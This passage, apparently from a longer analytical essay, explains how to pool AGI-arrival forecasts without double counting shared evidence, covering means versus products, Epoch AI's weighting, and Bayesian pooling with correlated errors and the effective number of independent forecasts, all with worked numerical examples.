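The product also depends heavily on the prior. With a 20% prior, five copies of a 70% forecast give more than 99.99%. With a 90% prior, they give about 1%, because the rule counts each copy as new evidence for lowering the probability from 90%. Someone who multiplies evidence therefore needs to know the forecasters' prior as well as what evidence they share.

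Averaging is not always correct. If the five forecasters had started from 50% and each reached 70% on separate evidence, the right answer would be 98.6%, and the means would be far too cautious. *Extremizing*, which moves a pooled probability away from 50% or from a base rate, is meant to correct this. A reader can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the evidence was shared or separate.

An analyst who knows about the copying can correct for it with weights. In the second example, weighting each copy at one quarter and the separate forecaster at one half brings both means back to 50%.

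### Standard errors and the researcher survey

Even when repeated answers leave an average unchanged, they can make it look too certain. The *standard error of the mean* estimates how far an average would vary from one sample to another. For $n$ independent answers with standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Entering every answer four times halves the standard error without changing the average. For five identical copies of 70%, $s$ is zero, so the standard error is zero too, and an analyst who reported it would wrongly present the average as certain.

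This matters most for Grace's researcher survey, because it has so many respondents. Earlier analyses of the survey plotted the arithmetic mean of the respondents' curves with a 95% *bootstrap interval*. An analyst makes one by repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents, recalculating the mean each time and measuring how much it varies. Adamczewski warns that casual readers may mistake this narrow band for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot. He replaced the bootstrap interval with a band showing the middle half of the respondents.

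Individual answers vary far more than the standard error of their average would suggest. In 2023, researchers gave an average chance of about 35% that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, but 15% of them said 4% or less, and another 15% said 75% or more. If the answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 900 answers would have a standard error of one point.

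The bootstrap also treats respondents as separate draws, so it can't detect an error that they all share. For example, the survey asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half when its probability would reach certain levels. For machines that can do every task, the median probability given for 20 years ahead was 30%, but the median time given for a 50% probability was 20 years. The answer for the same horizon therefore depends on the wording, and at least one of the groups must share an error from it. A bigger sample would narrow the interval without reducing that error.

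Grace's team had used the arithmetic mean. Adamczewski preferred the median, mostly for convenience, though he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The median gives the same result whether an analyst pools curves *vertically*, by combining everyone's probabilities for a given year, or *horizontally*, by combining everyone's years for a given probability. The arithmetic mean doesn't, and it is useless here for horizontal pooling. When respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 90% chance of doing every task, the mean answer was about 457,000 years away and the median was 50 years away.

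The geometric mean of odds failed for a different reason. Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean zero however many people disagree, and a 0% together with a 100% makes it undefined. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depended on where he set the limit. When he restricted all answers to between roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds came close to the arithmetic mean. He thought that limit was much too strict, since the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% points.

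Fitting curves to respondents' answers can make their forecasts more extreme. The earlier analyses fitted each respondent's three points with a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves whose two adjustable parameters can't match every set of three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That adds only ten percentage points to one entry in an arithmetic mean, but it multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski found that better-fitting curves made little difference to the mean and the median, the only pools he could calculate.

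Changing from the mean to the median made much more difference. For each milestone he compared, the median curve started below the mean and later rose above it, so the median was always more confident. This is because the median doesn't depend on how far the minority disagrees. If three people give 2%, 2% and 50% for an early year, the median is 2% and the mean is 18%. If they give 98%, 98% and 40% for a late year, the median is 98% and the mean is 79%. When the two who agree are copies of each other, the only separate opinion has no effect on the median.

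People often choose a median because a few odd answers can't move it far. That protection fails when opinion splits into two camps. Adamczewski found such a split over the automation of all occupations, with one large group of probabilities near zero and another near one for 2080 and 2100. Suppose 51 people say 5% and 49 say 95%, so the median is 5%. If three more people copy someone in the second camp, the median jumps to 95%, while the arithmetic mean only goes from 49% to 50%.

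Nobody knows how many of the survey's respondents share a source, so we can't tell how far copying has moved either curve. The mean is at least safer when a divided sample contains only a few copies.

### Epoch AI's two pools

Epoch AI's 2023 review is useful because it used different pooling rules for different kinds of forecast and published enough detail to check how those rules affected the results. Its individual forecasts are now out of date.

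Epoch AI weighted each forecast by the average of eight staff members' ratings of how much they trusted it. Among the models, Cotra's compute-anchor report got 50% of the weight. Tom Davidson's *semi-informative priors* model, which is based on how long AI research has gone without success, got 28%. Three other models shared the remaining 22%.

For the models, Epoch AI took a weighted arithmetic mean. It justified this by treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions are right:

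$$P(\text{AGI}) = \sum_i P(\text{assumptions}_i)\, P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{assumptions}_i).$$

The formula is correct only under the strong condition that exactly one set of assumptions is true. One reader objected to this condition in the case of *whole brain emulation*, which would produce AGI by copying a human brain in software, because emulation could succeed whether or not Cotra's route does. Her model gives 47% by 2050 and the emulation model gives 25%, so an equal average would be 36%. That is lower than her model's figure alone, although a second route to AGI should not make it less likely. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be 60%. The staff had given emulation only 3% of the weight, so the problem had little effect on the result.

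Cotra's report matters much more. Its 47% probability, given half the weight, contributes 23.5 percentage points to the pooled 27% for 2050, so any mistake in her model passes almost directly into the pool. People who found the model convincing chose this weight deliberately, which is different from counting the model repeatedly by accident.

An unweighted median would have favoured another repeated idea. Three of the five models use an *outside view*, which means they rely on broad historical patterns and give little weight to current AI. Their probabilities by 2050 are 11%, 8% and 8%, and the median of all five is 11%. As far as anyone knows, the three authors didn't copy one another, but if history is a poor guide to AI, all three estimates are too low for the same reason.

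Epoch AI pooled the judgement-based forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of odds. It argued that these forecasters had already considered everything they knew, so the pool should follow the best practice for combining expert opinion. The weights were 40% for Samotsvety, 23% for Metaculus, 17% for Cotra's personal forecast, 12% for Holden Karnofsky's and 8% for the 2022 researcher survey.

Readers soon complained about the overlaps. One pointed out that Cotra and Karnofsky influenced each other heavily in conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters already took the models into account, especially Cotra's. This reader saw a severe echo chamber, and so gave more weight to outside-view models. Another liked the separation of models from judgements but asked how independent the individual forecasts were.

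The review supports part of the complaint. Epoch AI explains that Cotra's personal forecast came from the same model as her report, with changed inputs, and that Karnofsky drew on several of the models. Staff who gave Cotra's model more weight also tended to give more to her personal forecast. One gave the model a weight of 83% and the forecast 47%, while another gave them 14% and 5%.

Metaculus and Samotsvety also overlap, since Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Anyone who forecast AGI in both places would have counted twice, in sources that together had 63% of the weight. The weights were not designed to correct for this. The staff rated how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated, and two well-calibrated forecasters can still repeat each other.

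Adjusting for double counting changes the judgement pool's forecast of 57% by 2050 only slightly. Leaving out both Cotra and Karnofsky raises it to about 59%, while halving the weights of Metaculus and Samotsvety instead lowers it to about 55%. The changes are small because the five forecasts for 2050 all lay between 40% and 63%.

Epoch AI averaged the forecasts, which kept the overlaps between them from pushing the result to near-certainty. It described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements as "posterior-forming", which someone might have taken as a reason to start from a model and update on the judgements. If they had used Davidson's 11% by 2050 as the prior and multiplied in the five judgements as separate evidence, the result would have been about 99.99%, even though no forecaster had gone above 63%.

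The Samotsvety entry already combined eight people's forecasts. While updating the review, David Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution to each member's forecast and combined the curves by the geometric mean of odds. He got 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, close to Samotsvety's own combined forecast but slightly higher at the near and far ends and slightly lower in between. The choice of averaging rule therefore mattered little for this team, but the calculation could not show whether the members had influenced one another toward similar views. The review then treated their combined forecast as a single entry, which at least kept a larger team from getting more weight just for having more members.

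### Combining platforms and methods

The AGI Timelines Dashboard, run by Goodheart Labs, combines forecasts from Metaculus with prices on two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi. *Timeline*, a collection of AGI predictions last updated in June 2026, reports that on 23 May the dashboard's median was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043.

Forecasts from three platforms may not come from three independent crowds. The same person can use all three, and a trader on Manifold can look at Metaculus before betting. Traders have a reason to do so, because a gap between platforms may be a chance to profit. If they close the gap by copying the better-known forecast, the platforms will agree more without anyone learning anything new about AI. How often this happens with AGI questions is unknown.

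If the dashboard averages the platforms' forecasts, the main risk is giving too much weight to the evidence their users share. A 2031 median would be no more certain than the forecasts behind it, but a reader could still become overconfident by treating agreement among Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi as three independent confirmations.

The questions differ too. *Timeline* notes that the dashboard mixes AGI questions like Metaculus's with markets on whether AI will pass a Turing test. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis of prediction markets and Metaculus, describes a Manifold question that defines AGI as able to do any intellectual task a human can, and says that judging this is fairly subjective. It suggests the different criteria may explain why Manifold and Metaculus gave different forecasts. Mixing the questions can widen the dashboard's interval even if everybody agrees about how fast AI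 will progress. It can also make the median earlier, if a machine can pass one of the Turing tests before it meets Metaculus's conditions. So the 16-year interval is hard to interpret as uncertainty about any one event.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that pooling happens within each author's forecast. Each author assigned weights to three methods of dating the Automated Coder, and the model then combined them. If two of these methods rest on the same assumption, a weighted average gives that assumption more weight but does not distort the stated uncertainty. Kokotajlo, however, became more confident because the methods agreed. Averaging does not add this confidence, which is justified only to the extent that the methods could have gone wrong independently.

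## Bayesian pooling with correlated errors

Kokotajlo had to judge how much the agreement of his three methods should raise his confidence. A pooler can calculate this instead, but must first state how the forecasts might be wrong and how strongly their errors might be correlated. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, worked out how to do this. The approach, now known as *supra-Bayesian pooling*, treats each forecast as data, like a reading from an instrument that may be faulty.

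The pooler starts with a prior, what they would believe about AGI's arrival without having heard the forecasts. Next they estimate, for each possible arrival date, how likely the forecasters would be to say what they said. Bayes' rule combines the two into a pooled distribution. The pooler never chooses weights directly. A forecast counts for a lot if the pooler's estimates imply that it would have been different had the true arrival date been different.

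In the simplest case, there is one well-calibrated expert, meaning that events the expert gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Morris's follow-up, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), proved that the pooler should then multiply their own prior by the expert's distribution and rescale the result to sum to one. It also derived a multiplicative rule for several experts.

*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) objected that the multiplicative rule gives the pooler no way to express dependence between their own assessment and the expert's. This is a serious problem for AGI forecasts because the pooler has usually read the same reports as everyone else. Suppose a report has moved the pooler from 50% to 60%, and an expert who has read the same report and has other evidence says 70%. Multiplying the odds gives 1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5, or 78%. But the expert knows everything the pooler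 knows, so the answer should be 70%.

### Dividing by the shared evidence

When the pooler knows what two forecasters share, the correction is short. Write $O_1$ and $O_2$ for their odds, and $O_S$ for the odds that the shared evidence alone would support. If their private evidence is independent given the outcome and the shared evidence, the pooled odds are

$$O = \frac{O_1 \, O_2}{O_S}.$$

Let $o_0$ be the prior odds, and let $s$ be the factor by which the shared report multiplies them. Private evidence multiplies them by a further $a$ for one forecaster and $b$ for the other, so the two forecasters' odds are $O_1 = o_0 s a$ and $O_2 = o_0 s b$. The product $O_1 O_2$ contains the prior and the report twice, and dividing it by $O_S = o_0 s$ removes the extra copy of each.

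Suppose both forecasters give a 70% chance of AGI by 2035, and the report they both read supports 60% by itself. The pooled odds are (7/3 × 7/3) / 1.5 = 3.63, which is about 78%. The product rule with a 50% prior, which does not correct for the shared report, would give 84%.

The pooled probability depends heavily on the probability that the shared report supports. If the report supports 70%, neither forecaster has added anything to it and the pool stays at 70%. If it supports 80%, the pool falls to 58%, below both forecasts, because each forecaster must have found private reasons for doubt.

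When all $n$ forecasters share the report, the pooler divides by $O_S$ a total of $n-1$ times and repeats any error in $O_S$ each time. Five forecasts of 70% pool to 93% if the report supports 60%, but to 85% if it supports 65%.

Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derived this rule from conditions on how a rational group should form its beliefs. Each forecaster only has to give two probabilities, one based on the shared evidence and one based on everything they know. They don't have to disclose their private evidence or even be able to describe it. AGI forecasters usually publish only the probability based on everything they know.

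Pooling is harder when only some of the forecasters share a piece of evidence. Suppose Ben and Carla have read a chart that supports 60%, Dan hasn't, and all three started from 50% and now say 70%. Multiplying their odds gives 93%. This counts the chart twice, once through Ben and once through Carla, so the pooler should divide by the chart's odds (3:2) once, which gives 89%. A pooler who wrongly assumed that Dan had read it too would divide twice and get 85%, which is too low.

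Dietrich generalised the rule to any pattern of sharing. Each group that exclusively shares some evidence must identify that evidence and state what it supports. With $n$ forecasters there can be up to $2^n - 1$ such groups, or 1,023 for ten people, which is impractical. But people in the same profession often share evidence. In Dietrich's example of a climate panel, only the physicists, the biologists and the meteorologists share evidence within their own groups, so the panel needs four more opinions than it has members. For AGI, a few groups might be enough, such as the people who extrapolate METR's chart and those who use Cotra's framework.

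Pollock's *Joint Probabilities* defends dividing by a base rate when the pooler knows nothing about what the forecasters share. The laws of probability alone allow the combined probability to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the two forecasts are. But Pollock proves that in nearly all the ways large populations could match the two forecasts and the base rate, the combined probability is close to the one this formula gives. The formula is therefore a reasonable default for two sensors about which nothing more is known, but a poor one for AGI forecasters, because we know that some of them use the same chart.

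All of this assumes that people disagree because they have seen different evidence. But two AGI forecasters can also interpret the same evidence differently. Dietrich accepts that ordinary averaging works better in that case, and his rule reduces to a pool of the forecasters' priors when nobody has private evidence. So before choosing between averaging and multiplying, whoever pools the forecasts has to decide how much of the disagreement comes from different information and how much from different interpretations. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same model with much the same data, so interpretation seems to explain more of their disagreement.

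### Common and private error in dates

Often the pooler can't say what the shared evidence supports, but can guess how strongly the forecasters' errors move together. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats a yes-or-no question on which each expert receives a numerical signal, normally distributed around one value if the answer is yes and around its negative if the answer is no. The best pool is then a weighted sum of the experts' log-odds. If the prior is 50%, the experts are equally good and every pair of signals has correlation $\rho$ given the answer, each weight is

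$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Every weight is 1 when $\rho = 0$, which gives the product rule, and $1/n$ when $\rho = 1$, which gives the geometric mean of odds. Values of $\rho$ between 0 and 1 give results between those of the two rules. For example, two forecasts of 70% with $\rho = 0.5$ give 76%.

Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed the corresponding model for an uncertain quantity, such as a date. Let $\theta$ be the logarithm of the true number of years until AGI, and $x_i$ the logarithm of forecaster $i$'s median. In the simplest version,

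$$x_i = \theta + c + e_i,$$

where $c$ is the common error and $e_i$ is forecaster $i$'s private error, unrelated to anyone else's. If their variances are $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then the error correlation between any two forecasters is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

It is the common error's share of the total variance.

Real forecasts are less uniform. Some groups share more than others, and some forecasters are more accurate. The pooler can record all this in a *covariance matrix* $\Sigma$, a table with each forecaster's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The covariance is $\rho$ multiplied by the two standard deviations. With normal errors and a flat prior, which favours no value of $\theta$ over another, the pooled distribution of $\theta$ is normal with

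$$\text{mean} = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{x}}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the forecasts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The mean is a weighted average of the forecasts, with weights that add up to one.

In a hypothetical pool of four forecasters, each has an error standard deviation of 0.8 in log-years, so a one-standard-deviation error makes a forecast too long or too short by a factor of about 2.2. Three use the same chart and give a median of 6 years, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The fourth works independently and gives a median of 20 years.

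If the pooler ignores the correlation, each forecast gets a quarter of the weight. The pooled median is 8.1 years and the standard deviation is 0.8/√4 = 0.40.

With the correlation included, averaging the three linked forecasts hardly helps. The error variance of their average is

$$0.64 \times \frac{1 + 2 \times 0.8}{3} = 0.555,$$

so its standard deviation is 0.74, compared with 0.8 for any one of them. Together the three deserve only slightly more weight than the independent forecaster, 54% against 46%. The pooled median becomes 10.5 years and the standard deviation 0.55. Counted from October 2026, the median moves from late 2034 to early 2037.

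The correction most changes the probability of late arrival. The uncorrected pool gives about a 1% chance that AGI takes more than 20 years, although one of the four forecasters put that chance at 50%. The corrected pool gives 12%. For arrival within five years, the two pools give 11% and 9%, because the effects of the corrected pool's later median and wider spread nearly cancel.

Winkler found the pooled distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". In this example, the sensitivity is greatest when the assumed correlation is low:

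| Correlation among the three | Weight on the independent forecast | Pooled median, years | 80% interval, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8.1 | 4.9–13.5 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 9.1 | 5.0–16.7 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 9.7 | 5.1–18.6 |
| 0.8 | 46% | 10.5 | 5.2–21.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 11.0 | 5.3–22.6 |

A rough guess at the correlation between forecasters' errors is much better here than assuming independence. If the true correlation is 0.8, a pooler who guesses 0.5 is wrong by less than a year, while one who assumes independence is wrong by more than two.

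A pooler who has their own prior adds it as if it were another forecast. Suppose the prior has a median of 30 years and a standard deviation of 1.2. Adding it raises the uncorrected median from 8.1 to 9.2 years and the corrected median from 10.5 to 12.6 years. The prior gets more weight after the correction because forecasts that share errors carry less information.

The common error $c$ averages zero in this model, so the pooler doesn't know which way the forecasters err. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, Palm and Zellner extended Winkler's approach in 1992 to forecasts with a known bias. If the three chart users typically give four-fifths of the true time, the pooler should raise their 6 years to 7.5 before pooling, which makes the pooled median 11.8 years. Without a record of past AGI forecasts, there is little basis for a number like four-fifths, and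 a bias of unknown size and direction has to be treated as part of $c$.

### Negative weights

The formula sometimes gives a forecast a weight below zero. For two forecasts with standard deviations $\sigma_1 < \sigma_2$, the weight on the less accurate one is

$$w_2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

which is negative when $\rho > \sigma_1/\sigma_2$, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

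Suppose Ben's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, Carla's have 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Ben says 10 years and Carla says 20. Ben's weight is 4/3 and Carla's is −1/3. The pooled median is 7.9 years, which is earlier than either forecast.

This follows from the assumptions, although it looks absurd. When Ben errs, Carla tends to err in the same direction, on average by 1.6 times as much. If her forecast is later than his, the most likely explanation is that both are too late and hers is further off, so her forecast helps indicate which way Ben is wrong.

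The result is reliable only if $\rho$ is known precisely. At $\rho = 0.5$, Carla's weight is zero and the pooled forecast is Ben's 10 years, but at $\rho = 0.9$ the pooled forecast falls to 6.7 years. Leaving Carla out raises the pool's standard deviation only from 0.45 to 0.50, so a pooler who has guessed the correlation would do better to set her weight to zero.

The simple split into common and private error can't produce a negative weight. If the same $c$ enters both forecasts in full, its variance can't exceed Ben's total variance, so $\rho$ is at most $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. Carla's weight can be negative only if she reacts more strongly than Ben to whatever misleads them both.

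People who mostly repeat shared evidence can also get negative weights. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a review of methods for combining distributions, notes that this may happen to a source with few private observations. In an extreme case of the division formula, a third person has read only the shared report and so forecasts the 60% it supports. Dividing by the report's odds then gives this person's log-odds a weight of −1. If they said 65% instead, the pool would fall from 78% to 75%, because the report would account for more of what the other two believe.

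When forecasters have seen one another's numbers, the best pool can give some of them zero weight. *Combining Combined Forecasts* models a single round in which experts see some of their colleagues' forecasts and update before reporting. Suppose Ben sees Carla's and Dan's forecasts, while each of them sees only Ben's. Their original errors are independent and have equal variance, and each reports the average of the forecasts they know. Ben's report weights all three original forecasts equally, so the best pool is his report alone. Averaging the three reports would give his original forecast more weight than the others and raise the error variance by about 6%.

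### Counting overlapping observations

Correlation is abstract, so it may be easier to estimate how much evidence each forecaster has and how much of it others share. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Zeckhauser, 1971) works through a case in which both can be counted. Two investigators measure the same quantity, one with 30 observations averaging 3.93 and the other with 40 averaging 4.25. Ten observations are in both sets, but nobody can tell which.

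Adding 30 and 40 gives 70 observations, but only 60 are distinct. The combined averages carry as much information as 54.5 observations, because the ten shared observations can't be picked out and counted exactly once. The best estimate is 4.12, with weights of 40% and 60%, in proportion to the 20 and 30 observations that the investigators don't share.

A source's weight here depends on the information it adds to the other sources, which may be little even if it draws on a lot of evidence. If all 30 observations in the smaller sample were also in the larger one, the smaller sample would get no weight, however carefully the investigator had collected it. Similarly, an AGI forecaster who has read a great deal, but nothing the others haven't, would get little weight unless they interpret the evidence better.

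In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) considered a decision maker who believes that experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information. He studied both normally distributed quantities and yes-or-no observations, and reported "surprising general insights" into how the dependence affects the decision maker's conclusions.

A small yes-or-no example shows how odd the effects of overlap can be. Two observers want to know how often an AI system solves a certain kind of research problem. Each watches two attempts, and one of the attempts is the same for both. If each reports one success in two, the attempt they share may have been the success or the failure. With $p$ for the system's success rate, the probability of these reports is

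$$p(1-p)^2 + p^2(1-p) = p(1-p),$$

which is the same as for one success in just two attempts. The observers watched three attempts between them, but their matching reports are worth only two.

If one observer instead reports two successes and the other reports one, the shared attempt must have been a success. The pooler can then work out that the three attempts were two successes and a failure. These differing reports carry more information than the matching ones. A single correlation can't capture this, because the amount of information depends on what the observers report.

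In Zeckhauser's case and in the example of matching reports, the pool falls short of what someone who saw the raw observations could conclude. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* likewise finds that, in its own models, the supra-Bayesian result generally differs from the "oracle" answer based on all the original data. When forecasters can tell each other what they have read, doing so is better than applying any formula to their conclusions.

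### Where the covariances come from

The most common complaint about supra-Bayesian pooling is that the pooler has to invent the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The pooler needs four variances and six correlations for four forecasters, and ten variances and 45 correlations for ten. Dietrich argues that it is unclear where the pooler's prior and model of the forecasters could come from, and that a group trying to agree on them might face a harder pooling problem than the original one.

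Winkler partly answered this by allowing the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to be unknown. The pooler gives $\Sigma$ a probability distribution and averages over the possible matrices. With the inverse Wishart distribution, the usual choice, the pooled distribution for log-years becomes a Student $t$, which gives extreme dates more probability than a normal distribution does.

Treating $\Sigma$ as unknown also makes the width of the pool depend on how much the forecasters disagree. The weights are then uncertain, and this uncertainty widens the pool more when the forecasts are further apart. With a known $\Sigma$, the width doesn't depend on the forecast values. In the four-forecast example, the standard deviation is 0.55 whether the independent forecaster says 20 years or 6.

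But one set of forecasts can't reveal the common error. The three chart users all said 6 years, which suggests that their private errors are small, with a variance of 0.128 in the example. That variance fits a total standard deviation of 0.8 with a correlation of 0.8 just as well as it fits a total standard deviation of 0.43 with a correlation of 0.3. The average of the three forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.74 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. The forecasts can't show which case is right, so they leave the pooler's beliefs about the common error unchanged.

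Repeated questions would help in estimating $\rho$. Geisser (1965), in *A Bayes Approach for Combining Correlated Estimates*, solved the problem of an unknown covariance matrix for a sample of repeated measurements, where the covariances can be estimated from the errors. Merrick, Van Dorp and Singh applied Winkler's error model to a questionnaire of pairwise comparisons, which gives a pooler several answers from each expert. For AGI, $\rho$ has to be estimated from forecasts of other things.

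*Calibrating and Aggregating Expert Judgement* explains that practitioners have preferred averaging to Bayesian pooling because Bayesian pools are too sensitive to their inputs and the model of the experts is hard to specify. Early Bayesian models treated all experts as interchangeable, didn't check their calibration, and often produced very narrow, overconfident distributions. A pooler who wants to avoid double counting could therefore make the problem worse by choosing the wrong model.

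A pooler who leaves out $\Sigma$ and multiplies the forecasts as independent evidence is still choosing a value for every correlation. That value is zero, the one value we can rule out for AGI. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) describes high dependence as typical of expert opinions and as the main difficulty in combining them. Sorting the forecasters into a few groups and choosing one correlation for each requires far fewer numbers than a full matrix. The groups can be based on shared documents, as well as on the common biases, backgrounds and experience that *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts* (Wilson and Farrow, 2018) lists.

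I would trust such a pool only after seeing it recalculated with several groupings.

### Priors that forecasters share

Winkler's model assumes that errors are unrelated to the truth, but a forecaster who starts from a prior violates this assumption. Suppose Ben and Carla both start from a prior with a median of 30 years and a standard deviation of 1 in log-years. Each then finds independent evidence that is as strong as the prior and points to 7.5 years. The midpoint on the log scale is 15 years, so both report 15 years.

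A pooler who treats the reports as independent estimates will also say 15 years, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Counting the prior and each piece of evidence only once gives the correct answer of 11.9 years, with a standard deviation of 0.58. This is earlier than both reports because each report includes the whole prior, so pooling them as independent counts the prior twice and makes the result here too late and too confident.

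Dividing by the prior solves this if the pooler knows what the prior was. For forecasters with different priors, Dietrich's rule divides each forecast by that forecaster's own prior, multiplies the ratios, and applies the product to a group prior. Suppose Ben and Carla both say 70%, but Ben started from 50% and Carla from 20%. Carla's evidence must then have been four times as strong as Ben's. If the group prior is the geometric mean of their prior odds, the pooled forecast is 92%.

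Few AGI forecasters could say what their prior was. They would have to remember or imagine what they believed before they had read anything about AI progress, and many formed their views over years. They could at least write down a prior based on how long AI research has gone without success. But if many forecasters used that prior and it is misleading, dividing it out of each forecast and then multiplying it back in once still leaves one copy of the mistake in the pooled forecast.

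### Conflicting forecasts and "never"

Assuming normal errors also gives odd results when forecasts conflict. Suppose two independent forecasters, each with a standard deviation of 0.8, forecast 6 years and 60 years. The pooled median is 19 years and the 80% interval runs from 9 to 39, which excludes both forecasts. A sensible reader would more likely conclude that one of them has made a large mistake and keep some probability near each forecast. The pooler needs an error distribution with fatter tails to reflect this, so that large mistakes are rare but not nearly impossible.

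A model in log-years also cannot represent the view that AGI may never arrive. Leaving out forecasters who hold this view would select for people who are sure AGI will arrive, and replacing "never" with a distant year would make the result depend on the year chosen.

One way around this is to ask separately whether AGI will arrive and, if so, when. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in roughly this form. The pooler can combine the probabilities of arrival as odds, combine the conditional dates with Winkler's model, and multiply the two results. If the corrected pool from the four-forecast example were conditional on AGI arriving, and the pooled chance of arrival were 80%, the chance of AGI within 10.5 years would be 40% instead of 50%. The overall median would be 12.5 years. However, the two answers are probably related. Evidence that AGI is hard to build should both lower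 the chance of arrival and delay the date, so the pooler can double count shared evidence of that kind in both estimates.

The division formula can avoid the split, because it works for any list of outcomes that exclude one another, and "never" can be on the list:

| | Before 2040 | 2040–2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence alone | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Ben | 50% | 30% | 20% |
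| Carla | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Pool | 49% | 22% | 29% |

For each outcome, the pooler multiplies Ben's probability by Carla's, divides by the probability that the shared evidence supports, and rescales the three results to add up to 100%. Ben's 20% for the last column is the same as the shared evidence supports, so the pooled probability stays close to Carla's 30%. As with the geometric mean of odds, though, if one forecaster gives "never" exactly 0%, the pooled probability is also 0%.

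## The effective number of independent forecasts and the size of the overconfidence

The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent, equally good forecasts that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. It is easier to interpret than a covariance matrix. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that its upper limit tends to be "remarkably low" for sources with normally distributed errors.

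### What n dependent forecasts are worth

Suppose $n$ forecasters are equally good, so that each one's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$. Nothing distinguishes one forecaster from another, so the best pool is the plain average, as Diebold, Mora and Shin show in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2025). The variance of its error contains $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, all divided by $n^2$:

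$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

The average of $k$ independent forecasts of the same quality would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives

$$k = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}.$$

In the second form, $\rho$ is the common error's share of the variance and $(1-\rho)/n$ is the private errors' contribution after averaging. Adding forecasters shrinks only the private part, so $k$ rises towards $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it.

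| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging a thousand forecasts reduces the error variance less than averaging two independent ones. Whatever the correlation, averaging five forecasts achieves 80% of the reduction that averaging can achieve, because it leaves only a fifth of the variance from errors the forecasters don't share.

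Forecasters whose errors tend to offset each other would be worth more than the same number of independent forecasters. Two whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones. But the correlation can't be that negative across a large group. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on language models that judge other models' answers, points out that if every pair in a group of $n$ has the same correlation, it can't fall below $-1/(n-1)$, which is about −0.001 for a thousand forecasters.

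The same count applies to probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with a 50% prior, each forecaster's log-odds get the weight $1/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ given earlier, and these weights add up to $k$. If everybody gives the same probability, the pooled odds are one forecaster's odds raised to the power $k$. Five forecasts of 70% with $\rho = 0.6$ therefore pool to 78%, instead of the 98.6% they would give if they were independent. Adding more 70% forecasts with the same $\rho$ could not raise the pooled probability much above 80%.

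### How far the error moves the dates

Suppose five forecasters each give a median of 10 years until AGI. Each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-years, any two errors have a correlation of 0.6, and the pooler has a flat prior. If the pooler wrongly treats the forecasts as independent, the pool's standard deviation is 0.8/√5 = 0.36. The correct figure is 0.8 × √((1 + 4 × 0.6)/5) = 0.66.

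| | Treated as independent | With ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 5 | 1.5 |
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| 90% interval | 5.6–18 years | 3.4–30 years |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 3% | 15% |
| Chance that it takes over 20 years | 3% | 15% |

Counted from October 2026, the first interval runs from 2032 to 2044 and the second from 2030 to 2056.

Correcting for double counting makes arrival by late 2031 over five times as likely as in the uncorrected pool. All five forecasts have the same median, so the correction leaves the median unchanged and moves probability into both tails. In the earlier pool of four, a later median offset the increase in the probability of early arrival.

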